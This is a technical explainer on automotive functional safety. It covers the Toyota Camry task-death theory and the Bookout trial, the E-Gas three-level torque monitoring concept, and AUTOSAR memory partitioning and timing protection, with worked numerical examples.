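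The damage from a stack overflow depends on what is stored next to the stack. Barr's diagram of the Camry's memory shows the operating system's data there, including its record of which tasks to run. An overflow in one task could therefore disable another, even if neither task's code referred to the other's data. This is why ISO 26262 lists stack overflow as one way memory interference can occur.

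A memory protection unit can block such writes, but the Camry's processor had no memory protection against stack overflow, according to EDN's account of the trial, *Toyota's killer firmware*. In the standard's terms, the 24 tasks effectively shared one partition. By NASA's count, they also shared more than 11,000 global variables, which code anywhere in the program can change.

### From a corrupted bit to a stuck throttle

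Barr presented his full theory in *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007, 76-year-old Jean Bookout left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed, according to a Design News article reprinted in Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The case went to trial in October 2013, and the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) covers a day of Koopman's testimony. Barr argued that the following steps had caused the throttle to stick open.

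1. Something corrupts a value in memory. It could be a stack overflow, another bug or a random bit flip. Barr reported six types of defect in the code that can do this, and the memory had no hardware to correct the result. He inferred this step from the code and could not say which defect was responsible in Bookout's car.
2. The corrupted value is in the operating system's record of tasks. One wrong bit there is enough to stop a task, which Barr calls "task death". Toyota's engineers stored many important variables twice so that the software could notice a mismatch, but they did not do so for this record. Testers confirmed the effects of a stopped task by causing one deliberately, a method called fault injection.
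3. The task that stops is Task X. The throttle variable keeps its last value, and the motor-control task continues to hold the valve at that angle. The accelerator and the cruise-control switches no longer have any effect. Vehicle tests confirmed this too.
4. The fail-safes stop as well. Barr found all five of the modes that NASA had described inside Task X, and most of the fault codes also depended on it. Under the later rules for ASIL decomposition, Toyota could not have treated the throttle function and these fail-safes as independent.
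5. The watchdog does not reset the processor. The software reported to it from a routine that runs at every tick of a hardware timer, and that routine carries on after Task X has stopped.
6. The monitor chip does not intervene until the driver changes the state of the brake switch. Whether this was an adequate defence became the main technical dispute.

In an optional further step of the theory, the throttle opens wider than the driver ever asked. While Task X is running, it overwrites a corrupted throttle angle within about 8 milliseconds, but once the task has stopped, the wrong angle would stay. Toyota had not stored a second copy of this variable either. Barr argued that a single event could both stop Task X and change the angle, because corruption tends to spread through memory, but nobody has demonstrated this in a test.

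The results for the other tasks suggest that the watchdog's weakness was general. Barr's slides combine tests by Toyota's expert Ashish Arora and the plaintiffs' expert Steven Loudon with an analysis of the code. For 15 of the 24 tasks, at least one vehicle test ended without any protection detecting that the task had stopped. The watchdog detected the stoppage of only one task. For the other eight, the engine stalled or the controller cut its power, but for four of them this happened only after the driver had moved a pedal.

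Eight of the 15 undetected cases involve tasks that start or end the spark in one cylinder. Losing one of those tasks would more plausibly make the engine run roughly than race, which makes the total less alarming. Still, a watchdog that checked every task would have caught all 15. Barr also found that the design tolerated processor overloads of up to 1.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel about 40 metres.

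### What the brake pedal does

The monitor chip's defence is the "brake echo check", which compares the main processor's report of whether the driver is braking with the state of the brake switch. After Task X stops, the report no longer changes. As soon as the driver presses or releases the brake, the report and the switch no longer match, and the chip limits the throttle to less than 10 degrees.

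If the driver's foot is off the brake when the task stops, the first press of the brake should end the unintended acceleration, but the car can gain a lot of speed before then. In one of Loudon's tests, a car with a set speed of 68 mph went past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

The check is much weaker if the driver is already braking, even lightly, because the brake switch is already on and pressing harder does not change it. Loudon's tests confirmed that the fail-safe acted only after the driver had fully released the brake. In the federal case before Selna, Barr said the driver had to release it for about a fifth of a second. A driver in a runaway car has little reason to do so, and Barr noted that many people who pump the pedal never release it completely. Pumping also uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes, which the engine does not replenish while the throttle is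 wide open.

NHTSA considered this second situation harmless because a driver who is braking is normally not accelerating, so the throttle would be stuck at idle. This is a serious objection to the theory, which requires an open throttle and a brake switch that is already on. There seem to be only a few ways for both to happen. The driver might be pressing both pedals, or the task might stop in the brief interval between the first touch of the brake and the closing of the throttle. Otherwise, the corruption itself has to open the throttle, which no test has reproduced. Loudon's tests showed that the check has a gap, but not how often the conditions for it would arise in ordinary driving.

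Barr proposed that the monitor chip instead reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the necessary signals and enough spare capacity, so he put the cost per car at zero. Like the outside checks of engine torque in the E-Gas concept, the rule would have worked without anyone knowing which task had failed. Toyota was poorly placed to notice that this check was missing, because it did not have the chip's source code and did not review it. NASA did not receive the code either.

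### The verdict and the regulator's reply

Toyota said the Oklahoma crash happened because Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Its expert said the throttle system had "layers of protection" and described the brake echo check as a deliberate fail-safe. A Toyota witness named Ishii had said before the trial that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important.

The plaintiffs relied on physical evidence as well as the code. Koopman (2014) lists 150 feet of skid marks, which implied that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. Barr added that inspections had found no mechanical problem and that photographs showed no sign of a trapped floor mat. He acknowledged that he could not identify the defect with certainty. The controller kept no record of software failures, and restarting the car would have cleared the problem. Barr concluded that the death of Task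 X was more likely than not.

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. It also found that the company had acted with "reckless disregard", according to an article reprinted in Mecrisp-Stellaris Folkdoc's *Critical Systems*. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set punitive damages. Plaintiffs in a civil trial need only show that their account is more likely than not, so the verdict does not establish that the chain of events took place.

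Selna was more cautious when he ruled on the evidence in the federal case that same month. That case concerned another 2005 Camry, which had hit a school building in 2009. Selna allowed Barr to explain task death and how the fail-safe might not have engaged, but not to testify that software had caused the crash. He saw a gap between "mere possibility and a reasonable certainty of cause". He also excluded evidence of a supposed bug that could open an idling throttle to 84 degrees, because the experts had said it could be tested but had not tested it.

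However, Koopman's opinion about the single point of failure was admissible. He had argued that a safety analysis should assume such a part can fail in any way, so an engineer can object to the design without predicting the exact failure. ISO 26262 similarly requires the developer to show that interference cannot occur. By this reasoning, the unprotected task record and the fail-safes inside Task X were serious flaws whether or not they ever caused a crash.

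NHTSA returned to Barr's theory in 2015, when it rejected a petition about low-speed surges in Toyota Corollas. Those cars had a control module from a different supplier and substantially different software, but the agency assessed the theory anyway. It objected that Barr had not identified a specific defect or reproduced a failure under real driving conditions. It also noted that fault injection had not produced a sudden increase in throttle opening or a loss of braking.

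NHTSA's definition of "sudden acceleration" covers only acceleration that starts from a standstill or very low speed, and explicitly excludes throttles that stick open. Task death would mainly produce a stuck throttle, so it is a poor explanation for most of the parking-lot complaints, but a more plausible one for incidents in which a car was leaving a freeway.

NHTSA's best evidence came from its analyses of complaints and warranty data. If Task X had been stopping in customers' cars, some drivers should have reported accelerators that did nothing, or engines that lost power when they touched the brake. The brake echo check should also have left fault codes. NHTSA found no sign of these symptoms. *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, from Safety Research & Strategies, reports Barr's response that his team's analysis had been more extensive and that he had tried to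 contact the investigators but got no reply. The missing symptoms make it unlikely that task death was a common cause of the complaints, but they cannot rule it out for a single crash in a car whose computer kept no record of software failures.

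## The E-Gas concept: checking engine torque from outside the main program

In the Camry, the program that calculated the throttle angle ran in the same task as the fail-safes that were supposed to catch its mistakes. German carmakers separated the two. Their E-Gas monitoring concept, named after the German term for an electronic accelerator, adds a smaller program that works out how much torque the engine may produce and cuts the power if the engine produces more. (Torque is the turning force on the engine's shaft, in newton metres, or Nm.)

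Engineers have used the scheme in electronically controlled cars since the 1990s, according to *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016). *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang* (Drenkhahn, 2017), a lecture on safe powertrain software from the supplier Schaeffler, dates the first release of the shared specification to 2002 and lists Volkswagen, Audi, Daimler, BMW and Porsche as the carmakers behind it, together with their suppliers. A version that covers multi-core processors was still new when *Efficient application of multicore processors as substitute of the EGAS ETC monitoring* (2016) appeared.

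Drenkhahn explains that full duplication is too expensive for cars, and that the usual alternative is to run a function and its monitor on different processors. E-Gas is a cheaper variant in which the monitoring program runs on the same processor as the engine program, and a small extra chip checks that processor.

### The three levels

Level 1 is the engine program itself. It reads the accelerator pedal, works out how much torque the driver wants, and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition to produce it. Other functions also request torque. For example, cruise control may request more, and stability control may request less when a wheel is slipping. *A New Approach to Functional and Software Structure for Engine Management Systems* (Gerhardt, Hönninger and Bischof, late 1990s) presents Bosch's ME7 controller, in which one central part of the software weighs these requests against each other.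 Level 1 also contains the functions that make the engine run cleanly, smoothly and economically, so it is large and changes often.

Level 2 has the much simpler task of checking whether the engine is producing more torque than anyone has legitimately requested. It reads the pedal sensors itself and calculates a permitted torque with a simplified formula. Because production cars rarely have a torque sensor, it estimates the actual torque from measurements such as airflow into the engine. If the estimate stays above the permitted torque for too long, level 2 switches off the throttle motor or limits the fuel.

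Level 3 checks that the main processor, which runs both programs, is working correctly. It consists of test routines on that processor and a separate monitoring chip. The chip has its own line to the power stages, the circuits that drive the throttle motor and the fuel injectors, so it can stop the engine without the main processor.

### A runaway demand in numbers

The values in this example are illustrative, since engineers choose them for each engine and car. A driver holds the pedal at 20%. Level 1 translates this into 60 Nm for the wheels and adds 10 Nm for the alternator and air conditioning, for a total of 70 Nm. Level 2's simpler formula gives a permitted torque of 75 Nm. The engineers allow a tolerance of 30 Nm for sensor and estimation errors, so level 2 counts any reading above 105 Nm as excessive. It checks every 10 milliseconds and reacts after 20 excessive readings in a row.

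A bug in level 1 now raises the demand to 200 Nm, and the engine's torque climbs by 1 Nm per millisecond.

| Time after the fault | Actual torque | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 70 Nm | Level 1 starts to demand 200 Nm |
| 40 ms | 110 Nm | Level 2 gets its first reading above 105 Nm |
| 130 ms | 200 Nm | The engine reaches the false demand |
| 230 ms | 200 Nm | Level 2 gets its twentieth excessive reading and cuts the power |
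| 330 ms | below 105 Nm | The torque has died away |

The wait between 40 and 230 milliseconds is called the debounce time. The fault reaction time is the next 100 milliseconds, from when level 2 cuts the power until the torque has died away. ISO 26262 calls the whole 330 milliseconds the fault handling time interval. In a 1,500-kilogram car with an overall gear ratio of 5 and wheels of 0.3 metres radius, the extra 130 Nm produces a force of 130 × 5 / 0.3 ≈ 2,170 newtons. This force accelerates the car at about 1.4 m/s², so the car gains less than 2 km/h before the torque is gone.

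A shorter debounce time would reduce even that, but it would cause false alarms. When a driver suddenly lifts off the pedal, the permitted torque drops at once, while air already in the intake keeps the engine producing torque for a moment. Drenkhahn points out that needless shutdowns also matter, even though they are not strictly a safety problem.

The tolerance also lets smaller errors through. If the bug added only 30 Nm, the torque would reach 100 Nm and level 2 would never react. The unwanted acceleration would be about 0.33 m/s², or 12 km/h over ten seconds, and the design relies on the driver to correct it. The limit therefore has to come from a judgement about how much unwanted acceleration a driver can handle. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) reports a safety analysis of a generic electric car, carried out for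 NHTSA by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. Its safety goals mention such a limit but leave the figure "TBD", to be determined.

US law sets a related time limit in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 124, which requires the throttle of a vehicle weighing up to 10,000 pounds to return to idle within one second, or three in freezing conditions. Regulators wrote the rule for mechanical throttles. In 2012, NHTSA proposed amending it to include electronic throttles and to require that the brake override the accelerator, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*).

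Level 2 would also have covered much of the gap in the Camry's defences. If level 1 stops running with the pedal at 20%, the torque might stay at 70 Nm. When the driver releases the pedal, the permitted torque falls to the 10 Nm needed for the alternator and air conditioning, and the limit falls to 40 Nm. The actual torque now exceeds the limit, so level 2 cuts the power about 200 milliseconds later, whatever the driver does with the brake.

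Cruise control is harder to check, because the engine may correctly produce 90 Nm with nobody touching the pedal. Level 2 has to check independently that the driver has switched cruise control on and is not braking, because copying the cruise-control demand from level 1 would also copy any error in it.

### Questions and answers between two chips

All of this assumes that level 2 is running and calculating correctly. AUTOSAR warns that its self-test for processor cores cannot reliably report faults inside the core, because the faulty core has to process the report. A simple watchdog can also miss a failure. In the Camry, a timer routine kept resetting the watchdog after the important task had stopped.

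E-Gas instead uses a question-and-answer watchdog, which works roughly as follows:

1. The monitoring chip sends the main processor a question, which is a number that selects one of several test cases. The chip can generate the sequence with a shift register, a simple circuit whose output looks random, so a processor that keeps repeating an old answer soon gets one wrong.
2. The main processor runs the level 2 calculation on the test data for that question. One case might combine a 20% pedal position with 180 Nm, which level 2 must reject. Another might combine the same position with 60 Nm, which it must accept.
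3. The processor merges the results with markers that show which parts of level 2 have run and in what order. The resulting number is the answer.
4. The monitoring chip compares the answer with the one in its own memory and checks that it arrived within a set time window.
5. A wrong, early or late answer raises an error counter. At a set count, the chip turns off the power stages.

If a broken circuit makes every comparison return "torque acceptable", the processor will fail the 180 Nm test even though all its programs are running on time. The markers detect cases where the processor works correctly but something has stopped level 2.

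The monitoring chip can also fail, and nobody would notice until it was needed. Drenkhahn therefore recommends deliberately triggering the external watchdog to test whether the shut-off path still works. The patent application *Monitoring Concept in a Control Device* (European Patent Office, 2012) puts two independent monitoring units in the separate monitoring computer. Question-and-answer checks have also spread beyond engines. dSPACE sells a computer for trying out new vehicle functions that has a similar layered structure, with plausibility checks above and "challenge-response monitors" below.

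### Why level 1 can have a lower rating

The safety goal is to prevent unintended acceleration, and its ASIL depends heavily on how well drivers are expected to handle it. Drenkhahn's sample ratings are S3 for a life-threatening accident, E4 for driving on a country road and C1 because the driver can brake. Together they give ASIL B. Becker and colleagues assigned ASIL D to uncontrolled propulsion in their electric car, but ASIL B if the car starts from a standstill.

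With ASIL decomposition, the developer of an ASIL B system can rate level 1 QM(B) and level 2 B(B). Level 2 can prevent unintended acceleration by itself because it can cut the power whatever level 1 does. For this safety goal, the large, frequently changing engine program in level 1 then needs only normal quality management, and the stricter methods apply to the few calculations in level 2. In an ASIL D system, level 2 has to meet D(D), which makes it more expensive.

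Decomposition is valid only if the two levels are independent, which is hard to achieve when both run on one processor. Level 3 provides part of the argument for independence. If level 1 occupies the core for so long that level 2 cannot run, the answer reaches the monitoring chip late and the chip cuts the power. Level 1 has still interfered with level 2, but the engine stops instead of running away.

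The two levels share several other things, and each needs its own countermeasure:

| Shared part | How it could defeat both levels | Usual countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensors | Both levels receive the same wrong pedal position | Two sensors with different voltage curves, which level 2 compares |
| Analogue-to-digital converter | Both sensor readings are wrong but still match | Conversion of a known test voltage, or a second, digital route for one reading |
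| Clock | Level 2 runs too slowly | A separate quartz crystal for the monitoring chip, and a time window for answers |
| Memory | A stray write or flipped bit changes level 2's data | MPU, error-correcting memory, second copies of variables, checksums |
| Processor core | Both levels calculate wrongly | Questions and answers, or two cores in lockstep |
| Power supply | Low voltage upsets both programs | Independent voltage monitoring |
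| Compiler | The same translation error enters both programs | Different algorithms, tests of the finished code, evidence that the compiler is reliable |

One reason the monitoring chip has to be separate is that no program on the main processor can detect a slow main clock. If that clock runs 20% slow, the debounce time stretches from 190 to about 238 milliseconds, but every timer on the main processor slows by the same amount. The monitoring chip has its own clock, so it can detect that answers due every 40 milliseconds, for example, are arriving every 50.

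Protecting memory takes several measures because each one misses some faults. Drenkhahn notes that an MPU can detect a stack that grows too large, but not a wrong write inside the stack. A fault could also switch off the MPU or the watchdog by changing its settings, so the software should regularly read the settings back and compare them with the expected values.

The question-and-answer check can expose a compiler error in level 2, but only if the engineers worked out the expected answers independently of the compiled program. If they ran that program and stored its output as the expected answers, the monitoring chip now contains the same error. A mistake in the requirements is worse. If the specification permits too much torque at 20% pedal, both levels can follow it correctly and the car will still accelerate too hard.

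The software architecture can also undermine independence, because sensor values in a standard AUTOSAR system pass through several layers of shared code. The consortium examined how an ECU maker could still follow E-Gas, although the concept is not part of its standard. Its solution puts the monitoring software in a "Complex Driver", a module that is allowed to bypass the usual layers. There, the software can read the raw sensor inputs, test the converter without disturbing normal measurements, and test the throttle and injectors that it would use to stop the engine. It can also access the SPI bus, a short-distance link between chips, within a guaranteed time.

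### Checking the result or blocking the cause

A partition blocks particular routes by which a fault can spread, such as a stray write, and it does so for every program on the computer. Level 2 function monitoring checks the resulting torque, whatever route the fault took. It can therefore catch errors that arrive by legitimate routes, like the overflowing speed variable, which no partition can stop. It can also catch faults that the dependent failure analysis missed, as long as they lead to too much torque.

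But the check misses faults that stay within the torque limit, such as a bug that ruins the exhaust treatment or makes the engine stall. Engineers must also find a quantity that is simple to check, and update the check when the function changes. For example, level 2 will shut down a healthy engine if a new sport mode gives the driver 120 Nm at 20% pedal and nobody adjusts it to match. Partitioning is still necessary, because other software could disturb the level 2 program.

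The 2016 paper on substituting the E-Gas concept considered whether microcontrollers with built-in safety features could replace its three levels. Lockstep cores can plausibly take over much of level 3, because they can detect faults without waiting for the next question. They cannot replace level 2, because they miss mistakes in the engine program itself.

Electric motors fit the scheme with some changes. In a hybrid, the check must cover the combined torque of the engine and the motor. If the permitted torque is 100 Nm, an engine producing 60 Nm and a motor producing 70 Nm would each pass a separate check, but the car would get 130 Nm. The Bosch patent *Monitoring system for a hybrid drive* (Juenemann and Niemann, 2011) therefore describes a check that compares the sum of the two with the permitted total. An electric motor can also brake the car or drive it backwards, so the check needs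 a lower limit as well as an upper one.

### When cutting the power is not safe

Level 2 and the monitoring chip have one basic remedy, which is to reduce or remove the torque. Drenkhahn justifies this by observing that most vehicle systems are harmless when switched off. If the engine stops, the driver can usually roll to the side of the road and use the mechanical brakes.

Becker and colleagues gave ASIL D both to uncontrolled propulsion and to a loss of power that slows the car much more than the driver intended. A monitor that shuts down too readily could therefore violate one ASIL D goal while protecting another. To address this, they give seven example safe states. If one pedal sensor fails, the car may still deliver torque but build it up more slowly, so that the driver has time to react. Stronger measures limit the speed, and the torque goes to zero only when nothing else works. In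 each case the driver gets a warning and the reduction is controlled, unlike in the hazardous loss of power.

Steering has no equivalent of coasting to the roadside. If the motor in ordinary power steering stops, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. In a steer-by-wire car without a mechanical connection, switching off the steering leaves the driver with no control over direction. Automated driving has a similar problem. Grubmüller, Stettinger and colleagues argue in *Concepts for improved availability and computational power in automated driving* (2018) that cars need fail-operational designs, which keep working after a fault, from SAE level 3 upwards. At that level the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may stop watching the road, so nobody is ready to take over instantly.

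A function and a checker cannot provide this by themselves. When they disagree, the system can detect a fault but cannot tell which of them is right, so the only cautious response is to stop. With three channels, two can outvote the third and the system can keep operating. Elektrobit's *The Safe State* (2015) gives Nissan's steer-by-wire system as an example of this two-out-of-three arrangement. The presentation notes that such redundancy requires more ECUs and wiring, and adds weight, power consumption and complexity. It also cites market studies from 2013 and 2015 that estimated buyers would pay €1,500 to €3,000 extra for a self-driving mid-size car.

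## An AUTOSAR controller: memory partitions and time budgets

The level 2 program in an E-Gas controller works only if other software cannot overwrite its data or keep it off the processor core. Many ECU makers get this protection from AUTOSAR's Classic Platform. The *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025) describes the platform as AUTOSAR's solution for embedded systems with hard real-time and safety constraints. "Hard real-time" means that a late result counts as a failure, even if it is correct.

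A steering controller with three tasks can serve as an example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Task | Rating | Priority | Runs every | Time on the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration log, which samples the steering motor for later diagnosis | QM | High | 5 ms | 1 ms |
| Steering assistance, which computes the motor current | ASIL D | Medium | 10 ms | 2 ms |
| Workshop diagnosis, which answers a mechanic's tester | QM | Low | On request | Varies |

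A QM task can have priority over an ASIL D task. Priority only determines which task runs first when several are ready, and engineers usually give the highest priority to the tasks that run most often, because those have the least time to finish. Ranking tasks by criticality instead can make the frequent ones late even when the core has time to spare.

### From software component to partition

AUTOSAR arranges an ECU's software in layers. The top layer contains the software components that implement the car's functions, such as steering assistance. The bottom layer is the basic software, which includes the operating system, the hardware drivers and the communication software. The runtime environment, the layer in the middle, carries data between components, so they do not have to refer to each other's variables.

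A component contains variables and functions written in C. Functions that must run at certain times are called runnables. The operating system cannot schedule a runnable directly, so the developer places a call to it inside a task. The developer then groups tasks into an "OS-Application", together with their timers and interrupt routines (short programs that run as soon as a device signals an event). Each OS-Application is one memory partition.

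On the steering controller, the developer might put the steering assistance in one partition, the log and the workshop diagnosis in another, and the basic software in a third. A component must run entirely in one partition, so if the steering component also contained a QM runnable that prepares data for the dashboard, that runnable would run in the steering partition, where it could overwrite the motor current. AUTOSAR lets suppliers of its operating system add protection between individual tasks but does not require it. If the operating system lacks this protection, the developer has to split the component.

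Components in the same partition exchange data through shared memory. The operating system provides a separate service for communication between partitions, so the log can receive steering data without write access to the steering partition's memory.

### Trusted and non-trusted code

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Operating System* (2025) distinguishes two classes of partition. Code in a non-trusted partition runs outside the processor's privileged mode, with restricted access to memory and operating system services, and the operating system always enforces the code's time limits. Code in a trusted partition may run in privileged mode with these protections switched off. The operating system counts as trusted.

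"Trusted" describes what the code is allowed to do, not how well it was developed. The specification requires the operating system to block writes to a partition's private data only when they come from other *non-trusted* partitions. If an integrator put the QM log in a trusted partition, it could therefore overwrite the steering data, so the QM partition on this controller has to be non-trusted. The steering software is equally well protected from the log whether its own partition is trusted or non-trusted, but making it non-trusted would also protect the basic software from mistakes in the steering code.

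The operating system must also prevent non-trusted code from writing to the operating system's data and stack. In the Camry, nothing stopped a stack overflow from reaching the record of running tasks. With this protection, an overflow in a non-trusted task would trigger an error before it reached that record. The protection would not stop a bit flip caused by a stray particle, because no program performs the write.

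### What happens when the log writes to the wrong address

On each access, the MPU checks not only the address but also whether the running task may read, write or execute there. AUTOSAR recommends the following protection against access to areas that belong to someone else:

| Area | Reading | Writing | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory, which holds the programs | Optional | Optional | Optional |
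| RAM, which holds changing data | Optional | Needed | Optional |
| Peripherals, such as timers and converters | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Flash needs little protection because an ordinary write does not change it. Software first has to erase it and enable writing through a separate mechanism. With peripherals, even a read can do damage. For example, reading an interrupt controller register may acknowledge an interrupt, and the program waiting for it may then never respond.

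Suppose the QM partition's data occupy addresses 4,000 to 5,599, and the steering partition's data start at 5,600 with the car's speed. The log keeps 256 two-byte samples in a buffer that starts at 5,000, and a bug makes it write to position 300. Positions are counted from zero, so position 300 is at address 5,000 + 2 × 300 = 5,600, where the car's speed is stored.

1. The core tries to write a vibration sample to address 5,600.
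2. The MPU finds no range that allows the log to write there. It blocks the write and raises an exception, which hands control to the operating system.
3. The operating system calls the "protection hook", a function that the ECU's developer supplies, with a code that indicates a memory violation.
4. The hook returns the reaction that the developer has chosen: terminate the task, terminate the whole partition, or shut down the operating system.
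5. The operating system carries it out. If it terminates the log, it also releases any resources the log was holding and re-enables any interrupts the log had disabled.

The stored speed never changes. However, the hook runs with the same permissions as the operating system, so on this controller it has to meet ASIL D like the rest of the partitioning software.

If the developer supplies no hook, the operating system shuts down after any protection error. A bug in the QM log would then switch off the steering assistance, even though the MPU had protected all the steering data. If an integrator turns on the MPU without choosing a reaction to protection errors, a bug that would rarely have caused wrong assistance may therefore become certain to switch the assistance off.

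G and Uppara (2021), in *Memory Partitioning in Functional Safety Compliant AUTOSAR Projects*, describe how to divide the RAM of an existing project by activating the MPU in the AUTOSAR configuration tool. They also give advice on tracing the resulting exceptions to their causes. An exception may reveal a bug that had gone unnoticed because the overwritten data did not matter. It may also mean that the configuration omits a memory range the program needs, so engineers must investigate each exception before changing the code or the ranges.

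### What switching between partitions costs

The operating system has to load new ranges into the MPU when the core switches from the log to the steering assistance. When the core switches from the log to the workshop diagnosis, the data ranges stay the same, though the operating system may still change the stack range if it protects tasks individually.

AUTOSAR states, without giving figures, that the switching overhead depends on the chip, the operating system and the structure of the application, and that it grows with the number of switches per second. As a rough estimate, if reloading the ranges takes one microsecond and the log causes two switches in each of its 200 runs per second, the switches take 0.4 ms of every second, or 0.04% of the core's time. A busy controller with 20,000 such switches per second would lose 2%.

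The overhead therefore depends largely on how the developer groups the tasks. Letting two programs that often alternate share a partition reduces it, and this is harmless if they have the same rating and neither can violate a safety requirement of the other. If they have different ratings, sharing a partition removes the protection that justified the lower rating.

### What the MPU leaves open

If the bug in the log writes to position 280 instead of 300, the address is 5,560. This is still inside the QM partition, so the MPU allows the write. The workshop diagnosis may give the mechanic a wrong answer as a result. AUTOSAR notes that components in the same partition can corrupt each other's memory. On this controller the damage is tolerable because both programs are QM.

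Trusted code is a more serious gap because it can write anywhere unless integrators restrict it. The specification lets them apply the same write restrictions to a trusted partition as to a non-trusted one, which catches stray writes to another partition's data. But code that runs in privileged mode can also change the MPU's settings, so the restriction is weaker than for non-trusted code.

**Basic software** normally runs as one trusted partition, so a memory bug in a network driver could corrupt the steering data. AUTOSAR does not specify how to separate basic-software modules that have different ASILs or come from different suppliers. The integrator therefore needs evidence that all the code in this partition is good enough for ASIL D, including modules with no safety function. The standard cannot supply this evidence. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) says that the consortium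 provides only an architecture, a description of its blocks and a proof of concept, so it cannot assign ASIL ratings to them. The companies that write and integrate the code have to assign the ratings.

**DMA and other cores** bypass an MPU that is part of one core. If the log could program the DMA controller to collect its samples, it could still overwrite the speed. The operating system lets non-trusted code write only to its assigned peripherals, so the integrator can prevent this by not assigning the DMA controller to the QM partition.

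The log then has to request the transfer through a trusted driver. That driver is allowed to write anywhere, so if the log supplies a wrong address, the driver will write to it unless it checks the address first. AUTOSAR provides a service that trusted code can call to check whether a given task may write to a given area of memory, but the driver's developer has to remember to call it. AUTOSAR's *Release Event R26-11* lists a DMA driver among the topics scheduled for the online presentation of the newest AUTOSAR release on 3 December 2026. A standard driver would at least give suppliers a common place for the check.

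A program can also do harm by calling the operating system's services, without writing to any forbidden address. The logging program might call the function that shuts down the operating system, or try to start a task that belongs to the steering partition. The operating system ignores the shutdown call because it comes from non-trusted code. It rejects the attempt to start the steering task unless the integrator has explicitly granted access to that task.

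### How long the steering task may have to wait

None of this limits how long the log occupies the core. To find out whether the steering assistance finishes in time, engineers calculate its worst-case response time, the longest interval between the moment it is due to start and the moment it finishes. On a single core with fixed priorities, the classic formula is:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

- **R** is the worst-case response time.
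- **C** is the longest time the task itself needs on the core, here 2 ms.
- **B** is the longest time for which lower-priority software can block it. Here the workshop diagnosis suspends interrupts for up to 0.5 ms while it copies a set of values, and the steering task cannot start in the meantime.
- **Tⱼ** and **Cⱼ** are the period and the running time of each higher-priority task. The only one here is the log, with 5 ms and 1 ms.

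The half-brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times a higher-priority task can start while the steering task is waiting or running. R appears on both sides because a longer wait lets the log run more times, which lengthens the wait. Engineers solve the formula by starting with a guess for R and putting each result back into the formula until it stops changing.

The first guess is C + B = 2.5 ms. The log can start once in that time, so R rises to 3.5 ms. The log can still start only once in 3.5 ms, so R stays there, well within the steering assistance's 10 ms deadline.

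Now a bug makes the log run for 4 ms instead of 1. One run raises R from 2.5 to 6.5 ms. The log can start twice in 6.5 ms, which raises R to 2.5 + 2 × 4 = 10.5 ms, and three times in 10.5 ms, which raises R to 14.5 ms. The log cannot start a fourth time within 14.5 ms, so this is the final value of R. The steering assistance finishes 4.5 ms late, although its code is correct and the log has not accessed its memory.

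The formula assumes that all the tasks may become ready at the same moment. If the log always starts 3 ms after the steering assistance, the steering can finish in 2.5 ms, before the log begins. An offset-aware analysis takes such fixed delays into account and gives a less pessimistic answer, but the answer holds only while the tasks keep to those delays. Chen and Hao, in *Integrating OSEK RTOS in L2 Virtual ECU for Simulating Timing Behavior*, applied both kinds of analysis to a simulated ECU and compared the simulation's timing with that of a production ECU. The simulated ECU ran an OSEK-type operating system, the type from which AUTOSAR's is derived.

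All these calculations depend on C, which engineers have to measure or derive for the worst case. On a multicore chip, traffic from the other cores can increase C.

### A missed deadline does not identify the faulty task

In the example, terminating any task that misses a deadline would stop the steering assistance rather than the log. The log takes 4 ms out of every 5, so it always meets its own deadline.

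AUTOSAR rejects this safeguard for its operating system and illustrates the reason with three tasks:

| Task | Priority | Planned running time | Period and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1 | 5 |
| B | Medium | 3 | 10 |
| C | Low | 5 | 15 |

If all three become ready at time zero and behave as planned, C finishes at time 10. In the faulty case, A and B both run too long, say by one unit per run, and B also starts its second run two units early. A then finishes its runs at times 2, 7 and 12, and B finishes at 8 and 14. All these runs meet their deadlines, but by time 15, C has had only one of the five units it needs. A deadline monitor would terminate C, the only task that behaved as planned, and let A and B continue.

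### Three limits on the cause

The operating system instead limits the three quantities in the formula that other software can increase: how long a task runs, how often it starts, and how long it blocks others. Developers set the limits before the software is built, and the operating system checks them at run time.

An **execution budget** is the longest time a task may use the core in one run. If the faulty log has a budget of 1.5 ms, the operating system interrupts it after that time and calls the protection hook, which can terminate the log. The steering assistance then finishes within 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 ms, plus the short time the operating system and the hook need to act.

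A **time frame** is the shortest permitted interval between two starts of a task. Without it, a program could stay within its budget on every run and still use most of the core's time. If a bug starts the log every 1.25 ms, each run still takes the normal 1 ms, but the steering assistance needs up to 12.5 ms to finish. With a time frame of 5 ms, the operating system blocks the extra starts.

A **lock budget** is the longest time a task may hold a shared resource or suspend interrupts. It limits B. If the workshop diagnosis suspended interrupts for 7 ms instead of 0.5 ms, the steering assistance could take up to 12 ms.

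| Fault | Steering response without limits | Limit | Steering response with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log runs for 4 ms | 14.5 ms | Execution budget of 1.5 ms | 4 ms |
| Log starts every 1.25 ms | 12.5 ms | Time frame of 5 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Diagnosis suspends interrupts for 7 ms | 12 ms | Lock budget of 0.5 ms | 3.5 ms |

The limits depend on each other. The operating system normally restores a task's full execution budget whenever the task finishes or waits for an event. A task could therefore run for 1.4 ms, wait for an event that has already occurred, and continue for another 1.5 ms. To prevent this, the operating system also enforces the time frame when a task resumes after waiting, even if the event had already occurred.

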